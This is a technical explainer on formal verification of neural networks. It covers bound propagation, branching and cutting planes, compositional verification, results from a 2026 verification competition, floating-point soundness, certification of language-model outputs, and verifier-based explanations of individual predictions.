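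The last step is to maximise the right-hand side over the square. Each input lies between −1 and 1, so the largest value is the constant plus the absolute values of the two coefficients. With α = 1 the bound is 0.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 3. With α = 0 it is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, which is the true maximum.

In a deeper network, the first substitution gives an expression in terms of the pre-activations of the last hidden layer. We replace each pre-activation with its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, collect the coefficients, and substitute lines for those outputs. We repeat this until only the network's inputs remain. We compute the intermediate bounds the same way, starting from each hidden neuron instead of the output.

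This procedure bounds the linear program through its dual. The two lower sides of the triangle for z2 are z2 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ x1 − x2. Multiplying the first by 1 − α and the second by α, then adding them, gives the lower line we used, z2 ≥ α·(x1 − x2), so the slope α is a dual variable. An LP solver would search for the best values of such variables, but every allowed value gives a valid bound, so a verifier can choose them by a simple rule instead.

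CROWN and DeepPoly use rules of this kind. α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient descent. In the example, the bound is 2α + 1 when α is above 0.5, so starting from α = 1, the method reduces α until the bound reaches 2. No choice of slopes can give a bound lower than the optimum of the triangle program with the same intermediate bounds, so the single-neuron barrier still applies.

Branching adds information that these lines ignore. Consider the branch where z2 is on, so that z2 = x1 − x2 exactly. Substitution now gives

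z1 − z2 ≤ −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1,

which reaches 3 at (−1, 1). But that input doesn't belong to the branch, because x1 − x2 is −2 there and z2 would be off. β-CROWN takes account of the split by adding β·(x1 − x2) to the right-hand side, with β at least 0. The added term is never negative inside the branch, so the inequality remains valid. With β = 0.5, the right-hand side becomes x2 + 1, which is at most 2. The bound is now exact, and the verifier still has not called an LP solver.

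One pass for a single output takes roughly as many multiplications as running the network on one input. Intermediate bounds take more, because every hidden neuron needs its own pass back to the inputs. For a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, finding the upper and lower bounds on all 300 neurons takes about four million multiplications. For layers of equal width, the number of multiplications grows with the square of the depth and the cube of the width.

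This work suits a GPU because it consists almost entirely of matrix products. A verifier can combine the passes for all the neurons in a layer into one product, and it can process many branches at once because they share the same weights. The simplex algorithm, in contrast, has to finish each step before it can choose the next.

The α,β-CROWN verifier combines all these techniques but uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. Ladner and colleagues report that in those cases it takes its intermediate bounds from α-CROWN, which tightens the relaxation before the integer solver starts to branch.

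### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that excludes part of a relaxation without excluding any solution the verifier is looking for. The joint inequality z1 + z2 ≤ x1 + 1, which closed the gap in the two-neuron network, is a cut. GCP-CROWN adds cuts to bound propagation by giving each a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits.

The harder task is finding useful cuts. BICCOS derives them from the search tree. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists when neurons 3 and 7 are on and neuron 9 is off. In terms of the binary variables, every remaining counterexample must satisfy

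δ3 + δ7 + (1 − δ9) ≤ 2.

If the bound is low enough even without fixing neuron 9, the stronger cut δ3 + δ7 ≤ 1 is valid, and it excludes twice as many patterns. These cuts can also tighten the bounds in other branches, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the same work there. Extra constraints can also save time overall. For example, the joint inequalities of Shmuel and Katz reduced Marabou's running time by 17%.

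Cuts and splits usually tighten only the final bound. Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the same inequalities to update the intermediate bounds at little cost. Its simpler version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box of inputs. Suppose we want to prove that z1 + z2 is at most 2.5 on the full square. Bound propagation has shown that z1 + z2 ≤ x1 + 2, so a counterexample would need x1 to be greater than 0.5. We can therefore discard three quarters of the square. On the remaining part, both pre-activations lie between −0.5 and 2, the tops of the triangles drop, and the new bound is

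z1 + z2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without a single split, where branching on the neurons needed three final cases.

Complete clipping keeps the inequality instead of enclosing the remaining inputs in a box. For one neuron and one inequality, the dual has a single variable, like β in the earlier example. The bound in that example is |β − 0.5| + |1.5 − β| + 1, which is piecewise linear in β and can bend only at 0.5 and 1.5. The best value of the variable is always at a bend or at zero, so the method finds it by sorting the bends. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one dual variable at a time. This may miss the best combination, but the bound is valid wherever the method stops.

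Updating the bounds over a clipped box takes 0.3 seconds in a network where full recomputation can take 10 seconds per branch. Clipping reduced the number of branches by as much as 96% on some benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues report tighter bounds across several benchmarks.

### Verifying a network in parts

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. If two neighbouring layers each have 100,000 neurons and every neuron in one affects every neuron in the other, bounding a whole layer at once involves 10 billion coefficients. At 4 bytes each, they take up 40 gigabytes, and many GPUs have 24 or less.

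In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) present CoVeNN, a tool that avoids holding the whole network in memory by cutting it between layers into consecutive parts and passing each part to an existing verifier. The verifier proves that the outputs of the first part lie in a certain box (the guarantee), then assumes that the inputs of the second part lie in that box. It repeats this for each part until the last, where it checks the original property. The whole proof is sound if every step is sound.

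The first boxes are usually too large to prove anything. CoVeNN therefore searches for extreme outputs of each part, which give a box that is probably too small. It then proposes a box between the two in size. If the verifier cannot confirm the proposal, it still returns the bounds it proved, and CoVeNN enlarges the box to match. In one example, the first pass limits two neurons to ±5 and ±10. CoVeNN proposes ±3 and ±5, but the verifier can confirm only ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough to finish the proof.

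The version submitted for review tested seven networks with 20 robustness properties each, on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory and with a limit of one hour or four rounds of refinement. Three of the networks are autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and the other four are residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many properties the verifier NeuralSAT proved alone and as part of CoVeNN.

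| Network | Layers | Neurons | Alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 1–2 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
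| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | | | 14 | 45 | 95 | |

α,β-CROWN proved 11 properties alone and 59 inside CoVeNN. It did worse than NeuralSAT mainly on the autoencoders, because several of its optimisations don't support one of their layer types, and nobody had tuned it for these networks. On the larger residual networks the two gave similar results, which suggests that the improvement comes from dividing the network rather than from a particular verifier.

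A network with 110 layers and a million neurons is far larger than those in the earlier experiments, but it has only 706,000 parameters, compared with 138 million in VGG-16. CoVeNN also answers only "proven" or "unknown", so it cannot find counterexamples. Forty-two of the 140 properties were not settled by any tool, and some of those may be false.

Passing only a box between the parts also loses information. If we cut the two-neuron network after its hidden layer, the tightest box lets z1 and z2 each range from 0 to 2. From that box, we can prove only that their sum is at most 4, while the triangle program on the whole network gives a bound of 3. Refinement can't help, because the box is already exact for each neuron.

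## What verifiers could prove in 2026

The hardness theorems do not show how hard trained networks are to verify in practice. The best evidence comes from the seventh International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, whose organisers ran 13 tools on a common set of queries in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the queries in the main track. It proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

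### Rules and scoring

Each team chose one of three rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the other three used one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Ladner and colleagues group the queries into benchmarks, each a set of related networks and properties. A benchmark's proposers set the time limit for each query, and the rules capped the benchmark's total at six hours. A benchmark with 60 queries could therefore allow six minutes for each.

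Tools earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. They scored nothing if they gave up or ran out of time, and faster answers earned no bonus. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which gave a benchmark of 12 queries the same weight as one of 1,080.

The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them and scored 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and PyRAT third with 1,813.6.

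Much of this success depends on branching, which means splitting a query into cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation, but never branches. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so branching may not explain the whole difference.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks. Some other tools matched it on the first two. Where the limits may vary within a benchmark, the table gives the average.

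| Networks | Size | Property | Time limit | Settled | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons | Correct turn advice over ranges of five flight measurements | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Two-level lattice | Up to 67 million parameters | Output above or below a threshold for all pairs of inputs from −2 to 2 | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 | 20 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | Same classification when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 | 18 |
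| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | Same classification when all 3,072 pixel values change | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| CNNs with certified training | 7 layers | Same classification when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 | 27 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same classification when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 | 123 |

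Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties, but this claim is doubtful for reasons explained below.

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The small input set helps to explain this. If only one pixel changes, the change reaches at most 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer, because each neuron there reads a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. The others stay constant, so they are stable and need no triangle. The change spreads in later layers, but the input set is still tiny compared with a box in which every pixel varies. Ladner and colleagues do not state how much the pixel values can change, so the 18 proofs are little evidence that VGG-16 is robust to changes of a useful size.

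The lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. MetaRoom, a benchmark for robot vision, has networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but its camera moves as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Three tools settled 99 of its 100 queries.

A query can be hard even when the network has few inputs. One benchmark uses a controller for a simulated drone that has six inputs and only 275 parameters. The verifier has to show that a measure of the drone's distance from rest keeps falling for every state in a ring-shaped region. This region is much larger than the box around one image in a typical robustness query. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 queries, while the next-best tool found nine counterexamples and no proofs.

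The ReLUSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Its authors rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, and keep the property unchanged. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation a always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is always on and outputs a. Two neurons can compute the same value as

2 + ReLU(a − 2) − ReLU(2 − a),

but both of them are unstable. At a = 2 the triangle relaxation now allows an output of 2.5, although the true value is still 2. The function, the input set and the answer to the query have not changed, but the verifier has more cases to consider.

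α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 ReLUSplitter queries, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52. These totals mix original and rewritten networks, and the rewritten ones had three times as long, so they do not measure how much time the extra unstable neurons cost.

The original verification times for ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, PyRAT answered each of the first 46 queries in under three seconds.

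### Training and timeouts

Certified training rewards a network for having good provable bounds, as Wong and Kolter's method did. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six convolutional networks with a recent certified training method. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out.

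| Data and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

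About 8% of the queries timed out on the roughly 36,700 images that the networks classified correctly. The overall timeout rate of 5% understates the difficulty because it includes misclassified images. A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so the query needs no search.

So many queries timed out that, for changes of 2/255, either network could be the more robust. α,β-CROWN proved the standard network robust on 66.0% of images and the wide one on 60.3%. The images whose queries timed out could also be robust, so the true figures could be as high as 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one.

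Training seems to affect difficulty more than the size of the box does. With wide networks, timeouts fell from 14.33% at 2/255 to 1.32% at 8/255, although each pixel could change four times as much. Training against larger changes probably keeps the bounds tighter, but it also reduces accuracy, here from 85% to 58%. Counterexamples also account for some of the drop in timeouts, because a query ends as soon as α,β-CROWN finds one, and it found them for about 11% of images at 2/255 and 22% at 8/255.

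### How the choice of queries affects the results

The share of queries a tool settles depends heavily on how the queries were chosen. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN could verify, so the 80% in the table understates how well α,β-CROWN could do on random images. The vision transformer benchmark excludes images that a similar method could verify easily, as well as those on which an attack succeeded.

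Kaulen chose his 60 competition queries by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. Eighteen had timed out at 1,000 seconds, and another 18 had taken more than 100 seconds. The score of 38 out of 60 therefore measures progress on hard queries and is consistent with α,β-CROWN settling 95% of the full set.

The competition also favours established tools in some ways. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, and several benchmarks have returned unchanged since 2022 or 2023, so developers have had time to tune their tools to them. Ladner and colleagues suggest reducing this tuning in future competitions. Several of the organisers also develop competing tools, although anyone can inspect the scoring scripts and results.

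### Wrong answers

The organisers recorded 1,135 answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 of them, and its developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the competition can easily check a counterexample but not a proof. A verifier that wrongly reports a property as true usually loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* points out that verifiers usually provide no evidence when they report a property as true, that they often have more than 20,000 lines of code, and that researchers have repeatedly found soundness bugs in them.

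SobolBox shows how easily unsupported claims can pass as proofs. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports the property as true if the outputs it finds satisfy it. Its developer says these answers are unsound because the search may miss a more extreme output. SobolBox still received credit for 204 proofs, including 115 on ACAS Xu, and the organisers recorded only two incorrect answers.

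ACT's perfect score on the vision transformers has the same weakness. The benchmark's designers filtered out most images with known counterexamples, and warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 properties, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored the same. ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, far fewer than the leading tools. On a benchmark of distorted digits, the organisers penalised it on seven of the eight false properties. Its result on the transformers could still be correct, but it needs independent confirmation.

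Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. SoundnessBench contains false properties with counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. SuperSimple's attack found none of these counterexamples, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 queries correctly, but it ranked below Vibecheck because it got the other one wrong. Vibecheck settled 53 and made no mistakes.

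SAT ReLU builds networks from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, using the construction from the NP-completeness proof. Its author knows in advance which puzzles have a solution. Four tools answered all 100 queries correctly, so some verifiers can now solve puzzles of this size. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers.

Ladner and colleagues name mandatory, checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. A small program could then check each proof, so users would no longer have to trust the whole verifier.

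### A verifier written largely by AI

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they described what they wanted and let the AI write the code. It combines established methods, such as bound propagation and mixed-integer programming, with a GPU-based branching procedure that they describe as "maybe new".

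Vibecheck settled only 56 fewer queries in the main track than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research by several teams. Bak's 2021 verifier, nnenum, finished eleventh, although it entered fewer benchmarks and ran without a GPU. Bak's experience probably helped Vibecheck, so we can't tell from this result how good a verifier someone without his expertise could make. Nobody has independently checked most of Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs.

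### Floating-point arithmetic

Rounding can make a correct proof about a network fail for the program that runs it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but falls to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

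Such errors can build up across a network and depend on the order of the additions. Manino and colleagues report that the differences are large enough to invalidate many of neural network verifiers' proofs. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but that guarantee does not cover every tool or machine.

The alternative is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, which ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and incorrect answers for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. VGG-16 has about 800 times as many parameters as the largest network tested, so exact-arithmetic proofs currently cover far larger networks than floating-point proofs.

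Earlier editions of the competition let counterexamples violate their constraints slightly to allow for rounding. As a result, one tool could correctly report that a property was true while another received credit for refuting it. The stricter 2026 rules prevent this, but Ladner and colleagues concede that counterexamples very close to the threshold may still depend on the details of the computation.

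### Verifying language models

The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, covers two tasks for chatbots: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and recognising medical queries. It uses sentences from each task and generated variants of them with typing errors, different words or new phrasing. The language model Sentence-BERT converts each variant into a vector, and the benchmark uses the smallest box around the vectors for each sentence. The property to verify is that a small classifier gives the right answer throughout this box.

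α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and refuting 662. But the classifier has only 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, and the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. In the other direction, a counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence at all.

Verifying the language model itself means passing a set of vectors through its layers. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), which develops fairness certificates, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) both use zonotopes for this. A zonotope is the set of points

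c + β1·g1 + … + βq·gq,

where c is the centre, the vectors g1 to gq are called generators, and each β runs from −1 to 1. A linear layer transforms a zonotope exactly. In the two-neuron network on the full square, the pre-activations form a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1). This is a tilted square with half the area of the box that interval arithmetic gives.

Verifiers have to approximate activation functions. For example, they replace GELU between −1 and 1 with the line 0.5·a + 0.171 and add a generator of length 0.171 to cover the error. Attention needs similar approximations for its products and for softmax, and the errors accumulate over the layers. Huang, Wei and colleagues propose tighter linear bounds for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

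*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the full GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. For a given prompt, the method tries to prove that the predicted next token still scores higher than the other tokens in the 50,257-token vocabulary when the vectors representing the prompt change slightly. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples.

These certificates depend on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples at this radius, but tests found some false certificates. With a multiplier of 2, tests found none in 150 trials on GPT-2 and 300 on BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters. Because the evidence for the larger multiplier comes from tests, these certificates are weaker than proofs from a sound verifier.

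Larger models need much more memory, but standard bound-propagation software keeps all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one GPU, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They adapt techniques from the training of large models to divide this data among several GPUs. In September 2026, NeuralSAT's developers Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, with Thanh Le, proposed ZonoGPT, a step towards verifying large GPT models with a specialised type of set.

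### From one token to a chatbot's conduct

A certificate for GPT-2's next token covers one prompt and one step of the reply. Guaranteeing a reply of 100 tokens would require 100 certificates, each taking the earlier tokens into account. A radius of 0.002 probably contains no other wording of the prompt, because different words usually have clearly different vectors. A small change to the vectors also cannot represent adding or deleting a word, because that changes the prompt's length.

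Covering all prompts is much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try every prompt, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. A verifier that can inspect the weights may be able to cover many prompts at once, but only if it can describe them compactly, for example with a box of vectors or a grammatical pattern. Another option is to limit how quickly the model's output can change on any input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this prevents attention from focusing sharply on particular tokens, reduces accuracy, and still gives only weak guarantees.

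*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMchecker, a tool that starts from one prompt and follows only the most likely tokens at each step. It then checks statements about probability, such as whether the text reaches a certain state with at least a given probability. If it follows three tokens at each step, ten steps produce at most 59,049 texts, which a computer can examine individually. The result covers only this restricted generation, so it does not rule out an unlikely but harmful reply from the unrestricted model.

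Even with a much stronger verifier, proving that a chatbot never gives dangerous medical advice would require a mathematical definition of dangerous advice, which nobody has.

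## Linear programs used to explain individual neurons

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) notes that proving or refuting a property does not show why a network makes a particular prediction. But a linear program can have any linear objective, so the constraints used for verification can also be used to study individual neurons.

### Changing the objective

We can find the range of a neuron's activation by keeping the constraints and changing the objective, as verifiers do when they compute intermediate bounds. Adding constraints also lets us study how the neuron relates to the output.

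In the two-neuron network on the full square, suppose an output above 1 counts as "high". If we require z1 to be at least 1.2 and minimise z1 + z2, the minimum is 1.2, because z2 is never negative. An activation of 1.2 is therefore enough to make the output high. If we instead require z1 + z2 to be at least 1.2 and minimise z1, the minimum is 0, which the network attains at (1, −1). The output can therefore be high even when z1 is 0. These two results are more informative about z1 than its range, which is 0 to 2.

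Both answers are exact, but the relaxation can also be loose. At the input (0, 0), the triangle allows z1 to be as high as 1, while the network computes 0. The program can prove an upper bound on a neuron's activation, but not that the neuron reaches it. To check that, we have to run the network on the input the solver returns.

Simple arithmetic gives exact intermediate bounds for neurons in the first hidden layer, so a linear programming solver becomes useful only from the second layer on.

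### "Frame", "Spine" and "Belt"

*Demo 2*, a page on Khalfin's website, tries this approach on the 49-3-3-10 digit network, whose linear program has only 28 constraints besides the limits on the inputs. The page proposes optimizing suitable objectives over the polytope to find how individual neurons contribute to a prediction. It describes the six hidden neurons as detectors of distinct visual patterns and names three patterns in the first layer "Frame", "Spine" and "Belt".

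In the page's explanation of how the network recognises a 0, the digit should activate Frame strongly, because a 0 encloses a space, but not Spine or Belt, which would indicate that the centre or the middle of the image is filled in. The second layer combines these signals into the score for 0. The page's formula has two minus signs in front of Spine and Belt, but it is clear from the text that both count against a 0.

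The linear program can supply only part of this account. For example, it could prove that Frame's activation stays between two numbers for every image within 0.01 of a particular image of a 0, and that the score for 0 stays the highest. The word "frame" comes from a person who looked at the pattern, not from those bounds.

We could test such a name by turning it into inequalities. For example, we might define a frame as a ring of pixels with brightness at least 0.8 around a centre with brightness at most 0.2, then find the neuron's smallest activation over all such images. If that exceeds its largest activation over images with a dark ring, the neuron reliably separates the two groups, but it might respond just as strongly to something unrelated. The network also computes the scores for all ten digits from only three second-layer neurons, so a single name for each is likely to leave something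 out.

The polytope in *Demo 2* over-approximates the network's behaviour, because straight lines can enclose GELU but not reproduce it. *Demo 2* acknowledges this but also calls the representation exact, which is incorrect. The error may be small in practice. If a first-layer neuron's 49 weights have an average size of 0.5, changing each pixel by up to 0.01 moves its pre-activation by at most 0.245 either way. For a pre-activation near zero, the envelope is then about 0.024 high, compared with 0.341 for pre-activations from −1 to 1.

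The page also reports a robustness test on 600 images, which measured how often the linear program gave the correct classification throughout a box around each image. Accuracy stayed high for changes of up to 0.02 per pixel. Digit 1 was highly robust at 0.02, while accuracy on digit 4 fell faster. If the sample contained about 60 images of each digit, a rate near 90% would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, so small differences between digits could be due to chance.

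*Demo 2* adds that the linear program seems to be a good classifier in its own right. But at small radii, its accuracy is mostly the network's accuracy, because as the box shrinks to a single image, the envelopes tighten and the program returns the network's own scores.

This unreviewed demonstration on one very small network shows that neuron queries can be written as linear programs. It is weak evidence that the resulting names are right, and no evidence about larger networks.

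### The exact formula of one region

For ReLU networks, we can avoid the relaxation by explaining one linear region at a time. OpenBox, a method from *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018), records an input's activation pattern and multiplies the matrices, as we did for the four triangles. This gives a linear classifier that exactly matches the network's scores throughout the region, with one coefficient per pixel for each class. A large positive coefficient means that brightening the pixel raises that class's score.

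OpenBox also explains why the input belongs to its region. Each boundary of the region comes from one neuron, and the coefficients in that boundary's inequality show which pixels keep the neuron on or off. The method explains individual neurons in this limited sense.

Chu and colleagues compute only the regions that contain training images instead of listing every region. They trained networks with ten hidden neurons to distinguish two types of clothing in 28 × 28 images. Each network had 1,024 possible activation patterns, but the 8,000 training images fell into 78 regions for ankle boots and bags, and 23 for coats and pullovers.

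An exact formula can still be hard to read. The network for coats and pullovers had cluttered coefficients, although it classified 86.8% of test images correctly, compared with 83.9% for an ordinary linear classifier. Chu and colleagues then trained a network with sparse, nonnegative weights. Its coefficients clearly highlighted the collar of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover, and its accuracy was 86.7%. More than 98% of the training images fell into a single region of this network, so one linear formula described its behaviour on nearly all of them.

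The explanation can change abruptly at a region's border. In the two-neuron network, the input (0.5, 0.49) lies in the triangle with the formula 2·x1, and (0.5, 0.51) lies in the one with x1 + x2. The outputs, 1 and 1.01, are almost the same, but x2 has no influence in the first formula and as much influence as x1 in the second. Both are correct, because the network's slope changes abruptly at the border even though its output is continuous.

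Chu and colleagues measured how often this matters by comparing the coefficients for 600 test images from each clothing task with those for each image's nearest neighbour. The coefficients were identical for only about half of the images. The problem may be worse in larger networks, because Hanin and Rolnick found that random points lie closer to a border when there are more neurons. OpenBox also can't explain Khalfin's network, because GELU has no linear pieces.

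### Sets of inputs that fix the prediction

A formal explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. If those inputs keep their original values, the classification stays the same however the other inputs vary within an allowed range.

For example, the two-neuron network gives a high output, 1.6, for the input (0.8, 0.1). If we hold x1 at 0.8 and let x2 take any value from −1 to 1, the output never falls below 1.6. If we hold x2 at 0.1 and let x1 vary instead, the output can fall to 0. The explanation is therefore x1 alone.

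VeriX finds such sets by starting with all inputs fixed and trying to free them one at a time. At each step, a verifier checks whether the prediction can change when the new input varies together with those already freed. If it can't, the input stays free. Otherwise, the input joins the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample shows how the prediction could change. VeriX has to check the inputs together because varying two pixels at once may change the prediction even if varying either one alone does not.

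The resulting set is minimal, meaning that freeing any one of its members would break the guarantee, but it need not be the smallest such set. Suppose x1 alone guarantees a prediction, and so do x2 and x3 together. Freeing x1 first leaves x2 and x3, while freeing x2 first leaves only x1. VeriX tries freeing the least influential pixels first. Its explanations for handwritten digits averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order.

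These explanations can include pixels that a person would overlook. For a handwritten 2, VeriX selected parts of the digit and parts of the dark background, because white pixels in those parts of the background could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3.

### The cost of one explanation

VeriX needs one check per input, so a 28 × 28 image takes 784 checks. Each check may have to compare the predicted class with the nine other classes, so one explanation can take up to 7,056 solver queries. The table shows average times for MNIST and for GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, when each free pixel could change by up to 3%.

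| Data | Network | Verifier | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 ReLU neurons | Complete | 161 seconds |
| MNIST | 60 ReLU neurons | Complete | 616 seconds |
| MNIST | Two small convolutional layers, 20 ReLU neurons | Complete | 4,957 seconds |
| GTSRB | Two small convolutional layers, 20 ReLU neurons | Complete | 12,935 seconds |
| MNIST | 50,960 ReLU neurons | Bound propagation | 1,841 seconds |
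| GTSRB | 106,416 ReLU neurons | Bound propagation | 8,770 seconds |

The last two rows come from a different computer, so their times are not directly comparable with the others. Bound propagation handles much larger networks but leaves some checks undecided. VeriX has to keep the pixels with undecided checks in the explanation, which remains sound but may be larger than necessary. On a small MNIST network, this raised the average explanation size from 181 to 331 pixels.

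*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX that tests pixels in batches. Its search checks half of the remaining pixels at once and divides them further only if the check fails. This takes two checks if every pixel is irrelevant, but more than one per pixel if all of them belong in the explanation. A variant that often finds smaller explanations needs between 10 and 1,566 checks for a 784-pixel image. Batching and testing pixels in a better order together reduced the average time on a convolutional GTSRB network from 1,898 to 251 seconds.

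Another option is to make each check easier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge similar neurons into a smaller network whose output bounds enclose those of the original. Any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check on the smaller network fails and its counterexample doesn't work on the original, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. This reduced the average time per GTSRB image from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds, still nearly three hours.

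*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the separate checks with a calculation based on bound propagation. Suppose the upper bound on a rival class's score minus the predicted class's score is −1 at the original image. The bound is linear, so freeing a pixel can raise it by at most a fixed amount. If four pixels could raise it by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, we can free the first three together, because their total of 0.9 leaves the bound below zero. With several rivals, the bound for each one must stay below zero. The method then computes tighter bounds for a smaller set of changes and tries to free more pixels.

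The table compares FAME with VeriX+, using changes of up to 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. The last column shows the results when VeriX+ takes FAME's explanation and makes it minimal.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
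| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues say FAME consistently reduces the size of explanations, but its explanations were larger on the fully connected GTSRB network. On the convolutional GTSRB network, the final step took most of the time and did not change the average explanation size. They also report the first formal explanations for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

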